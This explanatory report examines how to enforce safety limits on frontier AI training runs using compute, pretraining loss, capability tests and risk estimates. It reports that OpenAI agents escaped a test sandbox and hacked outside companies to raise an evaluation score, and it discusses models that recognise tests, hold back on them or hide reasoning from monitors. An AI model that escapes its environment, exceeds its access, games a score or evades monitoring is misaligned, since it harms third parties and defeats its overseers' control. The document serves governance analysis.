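# Enforcing safety limits on frontier AI training runs without an agreed danger threshold

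## How a limit on a training run is enforced

A safety limit on AI training is a rule that restricts how a company may produce its most capable models. Enforcing it means making the company better off keeping the rule than breaking it, through a fine, the loss of access to chips, a reward for compliance or a pledge that the company cannot easily withdraw. Governments usually do this, though rival states can also threaten penalties and companies can try to bind themselves. Enforcement is easiest when developers and their overseers agree on a threshold and can check whether someone crossed it, but they have not agreed on one for frontier AI.

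### Training runs and the limits proposed for them

A training run produces a model by computation, in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and code. The model predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The end of a run is less definite than the beginning, because a developer can always train a finished model further. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred trillion trillion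 of them.

Training a model near the highest current level of capability takes vast numbers of specialised chips, so only a handful of companies do it. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a few in China.

Limits on training frontier AI models became a pressing question in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. The damage happened during internal testing, so a rule covering only products on sale would not have applied.

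A week later employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, warned that AI research might soon run largely by itself and outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build those tools, and they named no level of capability or computation at which the slowing should start. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements to CNN (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are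 calling for a slowdown*).

Later calls were more specific about what a limit might require. A cap forbids runs above a stated size. A pause temporarily stops all training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Another kind of limit lets a developer continue only once it has certain safeguards. A waiting period lets the developer finish its model but delays the model's use in building its successor.

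Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His proposals for legislation favour milder demands. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include risk assessments before training, safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model works on the next one. To enforce a cap, an overseer has to check the amount of computation used, while a pause requires checking whether the chips are training anything at all. For safeguards, the overseer has to judge their quality, and for a waiting period, it has to track the time elapsed and have some knowledge of what the model is doing inside the company.

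### When breaking the limit pays

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats and bargaining during the Cold War. Coercion, he explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), means arranging for the other side to be better off doing what one wants once it takes the threatened penalty into account. No overseer catches every violation, so a company weighing its options will discount the penalty by the chance of escaping it. That gives the basic deterrence condition:

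p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the overseer catches the violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the limit.

Suppose a developer expects to earn an extra $200 million by exceeding a training limit and reaching the market a few months early, and the penalty is $1 billion. If the overseer has a 10 percent chance of catching the violation, the expected penalty is $100 million, so exceeding the limit is profitable. At 25 percent, the expected penalty is $250 million, and it is no longer profitable. The break-even chance of detection is the gain divided by the penalty, which here is 20 percent. Doubling the penalty would lower it to 10 percent, so a harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection. But if the law caps the penalty at $150 million, even certain detection would not deter the developer, because the gain would still exceed the penalty.

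The gain, G, is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, and it depends on what competitors do. A developer that trusts its rivals to hold back has less to fear from complying, but it would also gain a clearer lead by cheating. The calculation also assumes that the company weighs gains and losses equally and knows roughly what p is. It works poorly if the company's leaders believe that whoever automates AI research first will win everything, because G may then exceed any fine the company could pay.

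### Threats, promises and commitments

*Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes on strategy, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward it if it acts in accordance with them. A threat burdens the overseer when it fails, because the overseer then has to carry out the penalty, whereas a promise burdens the overseer when it works. For example, a government that offers contracts to every compliant developer has to pay all of them.

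Penalties often hurt the government that imposes them as well. A government that shuts down a leading developer's run may lose tax revenue and give a foreign competitor an advantage, so the developer may doubt that it would follow through. Suppose the developer in the example faces a 25 percent chance of detection but thinks the government would impose the penalty only half the time. The effective probability of a penalty falls to 12.5 percent, the expected penalty falls to $125 million, and breaking the cap becomes profitable again.

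Schelling's answer to this problem was commitment, a step that penalizes a party for abandoning its stated course or makes abandoning it impossible. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to concede.

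Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that officials negotiate from a firmer position when the law fixes their terms and the legislature will not meet in time to change them. Similarly, a regulator whose statute prescribes the penalty is harder to talk out of imposing it than one with full discretion.

Commitments can also be undone. The seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. A commitment that rests on reputation has another weakness, because it needs an audience that knows both the pledge and the outcome. Schelling warned that the device is unavailable where nobody can observe the outcome, which matters a good deal for companies that train models in private. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company.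 He described this as the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

### Preventing a run and stopping one

Deterrence discourages an action that the other side has not yet taken. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for making someone stop or undo what they are already doing. A party that deters can prepare its response, for example by laying a minefield, and then wait, whereas a party that compels has to act first and usually keep acting until the other side gives way. It also needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that complying becomes unnecessary. Finally, it has to decide how much to demand, which is clearer with "stop where you are" than with "go back", since "go back" doesn't specify how far.

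A rule against starting any run above a certain size is deterrence. An order to halt a run that began two months ago is compellence. Almost any new restriction on frontier developers is also compellence in practice, because they are nearly always training something. Schelling thought the difficulty of such an order depended on the activity. Fishing inside a twelve-mile limit is well defined, so the permitted amount can be none. With subversion or support for insurgents, even "none" is ambiguous, because the activity is complex and hard to observe or attribute. AI training without a threshold is more like subversion than fishing. An order just to pause does not specify whether the developer may do more reinforcement learning on an existing model or run the small experiments that prepare for a large run.

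One of Schelling's historical cases shows how a penalty can compel a party to act. In June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, so it withdrew. Truman could easily keep withholding supplies, and he could resume them as soon as the French complied. A government that controls a developer's access to advanced chips can apply similar pressure, provided it can tell when the developer has complied.

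### The assurance that goes with a threat

The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. Schelling argued that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance, and that people used to deterrence tend to forget this because the assurance is usually implicit. He admitted that he had kept his own children in order with vague hints of his anger, and that this stopped working when one of them pointed out to another that their father was already mad.

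The assurance has a place in the arithmetic too. If a developer that obeys the limit still runs some risk q of the same penalty, through error or bad faith, then only the difference between the two risks deters it:

(p − q) × F > G

With the earlier figures, including a 25 percent chance of punishment for breaking the cap, and with q at 10 percent, obeying has an expected cost of $100 million. Breaking the cap has an expected penalty of $250 million but brings a gain of $200 million, for a net expected cost of $50 million. Breaking the cap is therefore cheaper than obeying, even though the fine and the detection rate are the same as when deterrence worked.

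To credibly assure developers that they won't be punished if they comply, an overseer must be able to tell compliant developers from violators, and must consistently leave the compliant ones alone. Schelling's example was an army that retreats a mile under threat and wants to know that nobody will demand a second mile. If a developer honestly reports the size of its run, and the regulator lowers the cap to just below that size the following year, the developer will be less forthcoming next time. If developers expect to be punished whatever they do, they may even do what the overseer fears sooner. Schelling made this point about surprise attack, where a country that expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike first. Similarly, a company that expects a total ban on training has a reason to finish its run before the ban begins.

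### What a threshold has to do

A threshold is a stated value or condition at which a duty, limit or penalty begins to apply. An ideal threshold would have four properties, each supporting a different part of the enforcement process described above.

- The parties agree on it. Without agreement, a developer that believes it has complied may still face a penalty, which raises q.
- Someone can measure it. A developer needs to know during a run how close it is to the line, while it can still stop.
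- An outsider can verify the measurement. If only the company can read the instrument, p depends on the company's honesty.
- It tracks danger. A limit can satisfy the deterrence condition perfectly and still leave the hazardous runs alone.

People can sometimes agree without negotiating by converging on what Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out to all of them, whether or not it is the best one. The American Economic Association recounts that when people were asked how they would meet someone in New York City without arranging it beforehand, they said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Numbers can also be focal points. In Schelling's account of wage bargaining, a union can hold out for $2.00 but can hardly hold out for $2.0714, unless some principle produces that figure. A cap of 10^26 FLOP stands out because it is a round number, which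 is not evidence that danger begins at that level.

The July letter made some progress toward agreement. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". But people can know that others see this need without knowing where those others would set a limit. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. Both want AI development to go slower, but people who disagree this much about the size of the danger are unlikely to agree on when it becomes unacceptable.

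Even an agreed limit may lack some of the four properties. States can agree on a twelve-mile fishing limit, a captain can measure the distance, and a patrol boat can check it, but distance from shore is a poor guide to how many fish are left. A cap on computation has similar strengths and the same weakness, since a smaller run with better methods can produce a more dangerous model. Pretraining loss is easy for a developer to measure but hard for anyone else to check without the developer's help.

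The bill that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have put forward in the US Congress is at the opposite extreme. Casar describes its target as AI "too powerful for humans to control" in a post quoted by Common Dreams. That condition is a direct description of the danger, but neither a developer halfway through a run nor a visiting inspector has any way to measure whether the model has met it.

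## The proposed thresholds and what each one misses

Developers and regulators have proposed four measures on which to base a threshold: the computation a run uses, the model's pretraining loss, its results on capability tests, and an estimate of the risk it poses. Computation is the easiest for an outsider to check but the least direct measure of danger, while estimated risk is the most direct and the hardest to check.

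### Training compute

Training compute is the size of a run in FLOP. A developer must reserve chips and electricity well before a large run, so it knows the approximate total in advance, and it can keep a running count once training starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this measure appealed to regulators when bigger pretraining runs drove most progress. Such runs needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so a regulator could track those resources to find out which companies were scaling up. Scaling laws, which statistically link the size of a run to the quality of the resulting model, also gave a rough forecast of what the run would produce, so a government could prepare before the model existed.

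The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both set thresholds in FLOP. According to a comparison of the two laws by the compliance firm Secure Privacy, the EU regulates every provider of a general-purpose model and has an additional tier for models with "systemic risk", with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. SB 53's threshold is 10^26. According to the California Department of Technology, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that has only begun such a run and intends to finish it, so the state does not have to wait for a completed model.

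SB 53 allows training above its compute threshold but attaches duties to it, mostly publishing safety documents and reporting serious incidents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This suits a compute threshold, which works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for choosing which models to examine by other means. A university laboratory can tell from its spending on chips that the rules do not apply to it, and the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the threshold with giving the law a clear and narrow scope, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be improved. The threshold would work less well as a cap on training, because it would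 then stop harmless runs that crossed it.

The expert group that reported to California's governor in June 2025 recommended thresholds that consider a model's benchmark performance, number of commercial users and level of risk as well as training computation, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The legislature chose a single figure for computation and told the Department of Technology to review it every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for a measurement, but the definition is meant to identify models at the frontier of development, which are not necessarily dangerous.

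According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, including models that advanced the frontier. He attributed a large part of recent progress to better algorithms. When the law was new, its readers had worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, suggested that better chips and continued investment could push more models over 10^26.

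Better algorithms can make a fixed compute threshold ineffective. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP this year would take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, so a developer could fall below California's threshold without trying to evade it. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. A larger training run may also bring little gain in capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

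A count of one run's operations also leaves out the experiments that made the run efficient. Transformer describes companies using a lot of computation to test different training recipes before they commit to a long run. A developer could use several times 10^26 FLOP on such tests and then train the model below the threshold. McCandlish accepts that computation remains essential to AI development, but he wants policymakers to look beyond the size of single runs, at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

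His disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check how much compute a developer uses. He said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its compute use. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and it is easier for an observer to count a company's chips than to find out how the company divides them among training, experiments and customers. Anyone relying on outside estimates might have wrongly placed several Claude models above a threshold.

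Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish thinks the change could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This makes it easier to believe that the proposal is sincere. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress.

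The same news report, from IT之家, paraphrases McCandlish as saying that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face, another AI company, was one of the victims of OpenAI's July breach. McCandlish's remark needs care because IT之家 gives no direct quotation and its paraphrase makes compute sound like the whole explanation. According to the same report, Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so it had no numbers of its own to show that OpenAI's model was under the line.

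SB 53's second filter is its definition of a critical safety incident. According to the National Law Review summary, the definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, and a frontier model deceiving its own developer to subvert safety controls. A break-in at another company that injures nobody could fall outside the list, however large the model. Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have seen this problem, because in September he asked state agencies how to widen the list to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Lowering the compute line would not have been enough if the incident did not meet the definition. The compute line may have contributed to the gap, but the public evidence does not show that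 it was the only cause.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it is measured on the model itself, so it can reflect a better algorithm even when the training run gets no bigger. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar argument from Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Tenobrus argued that loss is a better basis for pacing than compute, even if it is not exactly the right one, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains.

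To calculate it, engineers take text or code that the model has not seen and divide it into tokens, the short fragments that a model reads and writes. For each position they record p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss, also called log-perplexity, of zero. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means that the model assigns the right token a probability of about 37 percent, as a geometric mean, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47 percent.

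In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss in shared safety standards. OpenAI measures this loss on code from its own codebase that it holds out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but wrote that he does not know what they will be.

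He asked developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, but did not propose 0.70 or any other number himself. Developers would stay behind that limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, so it can stop before it reaches the threshold. Everyone else's warning would depend on how quickly models improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's 13 published models for METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the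 older pace but less than five months at the newer one, leaving little time to negotiate what should happen at 0.70. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in the measure. Developers' figures are hard to compare because they use different test sets, mixtures of training data, and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces longer fragments gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the model's loss per token can be higher even if it is just as good. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 in a direct comparison that used OpenAI's tokenizer and, with OpenAI's permission, its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result for Microsoft,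 called this access a special case. He suggested that developers might have to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes and so removes the effect of token size. They would also need new shared test sets.

Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, either. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is extrapolated from the recent trend, and a regulator who adopted it would have a precise number that isn't tied to any known danger.

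The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. Real text and code are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If this floor were 0.50 for OpenAI's test set, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 percent of the avoidable loss. If the floor were 0.65, the same reduction would remove 55 percent. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow a larger jump in capability at each step.

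Critics object most strongly that loss does not reflect progress made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a loss limit would hardly have detected it.

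### How a loss cap can stop the weaker model

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Much of his evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives the following figures for four OpenAI models.

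| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If regulators had forbidden any model with a loss below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the rule at 0.876. o3, at 0.902, would have complied, although its capability score is 12 points higher. To stop o3, regulators would need a threshold above 0.902, which would also stop GPT-4.5, so no loss threshold can allow the weaker model and forbid the stronger one. GPT-4o and o3 are even harder to tell apart by loss. Their losses differ by only 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher, a gain that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits largely to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

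The scores come from Anthropic, which is a party to the argument. Its version of the index relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index. The ranking does fit other accounts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that GPT-4.5 used ten times more pretraining and OpenAI then quietly retired it, while reinforcement learning dramatically improved the reasoning of o1 and o3.

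Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The link between a measure and what it stands for depends on how people behave, and a rule gives them a reason to behave differently. Until now, developers have lowered loss to get better models. Under a cap, they would look for ways to get better models without lowering loss.

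Pachocki defends loss as a measure on the grounds that many research teams have put great effort into optimising it and that doing so still delivers consistent gains in general intelligence. This is good evidence that the measure remains reliable when people try to lower it. A cap would instead give developers a reason to keep the measured loss high while the model improves, and nobody has much experience of that. A developer could save some of its best data until after pretraining, when the official measurement is over, or choose a test set that its model predicts badly. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between training phases, which would make such manoeuvres hard to prove.

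The simplest way for developers to respond to a cap on pretraining would be to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make matters worse. A flawed scoring procedure can teach an agent to chase the score or to pursue goals that its developers did not intend. He cites Anthropic's automated measurements of misaligned behaviour, in which the scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models do behave better, a cap on pretraining alone would push developers toward the more dangerous way of gaining capability. But Kaplan also says that models are becoming more aware of evaluations, and the scores would fall in the same way if larger models were only behaving well when they suspected a test.

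Lorica points to another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then have a larger jump ready when the limit lifts.

Loss may still be a reasonable guide to one hazard, hidden reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it in the chain of thought where a monitor could read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan thinks that monitoring models can still catch specific misconduct, such as escapes from a test environment, if developers strengthen those monitors in proportion. Even so, Pachocki's proposal looks stronger as a way to keep models from outrunning their monitors than as a general ceiling on capability. He tied the first limit to progress in monitoring,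 which pretraining affects directly in a way that reinforcement learning scores do not capture.

### Capability tests

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks applied after all training is done and direct tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring. A capability test scores the model on a task, which may be an ordinary exam question or a simulated threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and assessors measure how much the model raises their success rate. Developers that use such tests state in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike a FLOP count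 or a loss figure, such a threshold refers to something harmful.

Choosing a benchmark score as the threshold is difficult because models can quickly reach a test's ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from 2020, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent without cheating. A trigger set at 95 percent would never go off, while one set at 90 percent would have gone off in 2025 and could not have distinguished between frontier models since then. AI companies have stopped reporting the score. Researchers can write harder tests, but each has its own scale, so the parties would have to agree on a new threshold each time.

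Measurements near the frontier are also noisy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In April 2026 Understanding AI gave METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. If a rule had applied from 24 hours, the company and the regulator could have cited the same range to support opposite claims about whether it covered the model.

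Combining many benchmarks narrows the range of a model's estimated score, but it can still leave unclear when models crossed a threshold. On the public index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 158.55, with a range from 156.10 to 161.24. GPT-5.5 Pro followed in April with 161.71 and a range from 158.95 to 164.88. Claude Fable 5, from June, scored 162.48, and its range starts at 159.33. A safety rule that began at 160 would have fallen within all three ranges. The central estimates put the frontier past 160 in April, but given the ranges, it could have passed 160 in March or might not have done so by June.

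Setting a threshold on an index also requires converting its points into danger, because the index only records how well models do on benchmarks. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers devote a quarter of their computation to safety by the time models reach 205 on Epoch's index. ptd put the strongest public model at 169 at the time of a damaging AI-enabled hack earlier in the year, and assumed that every 5 points doubles the danger. On that assumption, a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as one at 169. ptd admits that the conversion is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

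Models that suspect they are being tested can also distort the results. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of evaluation and training as loss falls, and today's main methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable. A model cannot easily fake success at a hard task, so a high score on a dangerous capability is strong evidence that the capability exists. A low score is weaker evidence, since the model may have held back or the testers may have used poor prompts and tools. A developer that treats a low score as permission to continue is therefore relying on the weaker evidence. Tests of conduct are even more vulnerable, because a model that recognises the test only has to behave well until it ends.

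Capability tests also come late. Developers can test partly trained versions of a model, but the result that matters is for the finished system, after reinforcement learning and with its tools in place. By then the company has completed and paid for the training run, so a test can only stop the model from being released or used by the company's own researchers. Testing can also be dangerous in itself, as it was in OpenAI's July breach.

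The public can test only released models, but companies also have stronger unreleased ones, which can change estimates of how fast capabilities are advancing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders cannot fully check those conclusions.

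*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a plan from the Governor of California, recommends that the state gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The evidence that a company is approaching that point would come mostly from models and experiments inside the company.

### Estimated risk

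Limiting the danger itself might seem simpler. A risk estimate gives the probability of serious harm, based on what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards work and who might misuse it. Analysts can produce one before a run begins and revise it at any time. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. With a ceiling of 1 percent a month, for example, the chance of a catastrophe over a year could reach 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent.

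A rule like this first has to specify which harms count, and SB 53 does so by defining catastrophic risk. According to Jefferson Public Radio's summary, the definition covers an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes over $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. The law does not set an acceptable probability for such an event. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess risk thresholds, so each company can set its own thresholds.

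The probability is hard to agree on because there is almost no record to estimate it from. An aviation regulator can compare a predicted failure rate with millions of flights, but nobody has observed a catastrophe in which humans lost control of AI, and its absence so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through two years safely would be 79 percent. If it were 0.1 percent a month, the chance would be 98 percent. Two safe years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.24 to 1, although the estimates differ tenfold.

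Without a record, estimates depend heavily on judgement. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, thinks the chance of an AI takeover could be as high as 50 percent without significant further precautions (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Amodei's more hopeful view assumes that people choose the right precautions, so both could be right. But a regulator would have to decide how much each precaution reduces the risk before it could tell whether a particular run was under the ceiling.

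In Gan's economic model, whether a developer meets a risk threshold can depend entirely on the chance of catastrophe that the modeller assumes at the start. The developer divides its computation among capability research, safety research and customers, and one policy moves computation from customers to safety research, mostly early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, the policy lowers it to 51 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. Under a ceiling of 20 percent, a developer following the policy would comply in the second case and be far above the limit in the first.

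The comparison between policies is more reliable. Under both starting assumptions, taking the computation from customers comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A regulator could reasonably use such a model to choose between two safety measures while distrusting its figure for the overall risk. A developer that wants to train also has a reason to estimate that overall figure low, while an official who would take the blame for a disaster has a reason to estimate it high. An outside expert can examine both sides' assumptions but has no measurement to show which estimate is right.

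The table scores the four measures on the properties that an enforceable threshold needs.

| Measure | Parties agree on a line | Measurable during a run | Outsider can verify | Tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly: the EU and California use it, with lines a factor of ten apart | Yes | Partly: chips and energy are visible, their use much less so | Weakly, and less as methods improve |
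| Pretraining loss | No: OpenAI proposes limits, Anthropic objects | Yes, in pretraining | Only with access to the model and a common test set | Partly: misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | No common score | Partly: the full result comes afterwards | Partly: unreleased models require access | More directly, if the test is neither saturated nor recognised by the model |
| Estimated risk | No | Can be estimated, not measured | Only the reasoning | Directly, if the estimate is right |

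## What happens to deterrence when the line is uncertain

None of the four measures gives a line that everyone accepts, so a developer may have to decide how far to go without knowing where the limit is. If the developer doesn't know where the overseer will start to punish, the overseer can fix that by announcing a figure and keeping to it. But an announcement can't settle where the danger begins, which nobody may know.

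### Where the overseer will punish

Suppose a developer can train at any size from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and each tenfold increase adds 10 units of profit. Relative to a 10^25 run, a 10^26 run gains 10 and a 10^27 run gains 20. The overseer catches every violation and charges a fixed penalty of 15. If the law sets the line at 10^26, the developer gains 10 by stopping there but only 20 − 15 = 5 by training at 10^27, so it stops at the line.

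Now suppose the developer knows only that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere between the two ends on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase then adds one half to the chance of punishment. If t is the number of tenfold increases above 10^25 and F is the penalty, the developer's expected gain is

10t − F × t/2

With a penalty of 15, the developer's expected net gain is 0 at 10^25, 2.5 at 10^26 and 5 at 10^27. It therefore chooses 10^27, even though punishment there is certain, so the uncertain line deters too little. With a penalty of 25, the uncertain line deters too much. Every increase in size loses money on average, so the developer stays at 10^25, although the known rule would have let it train a model with ten times as much computation.

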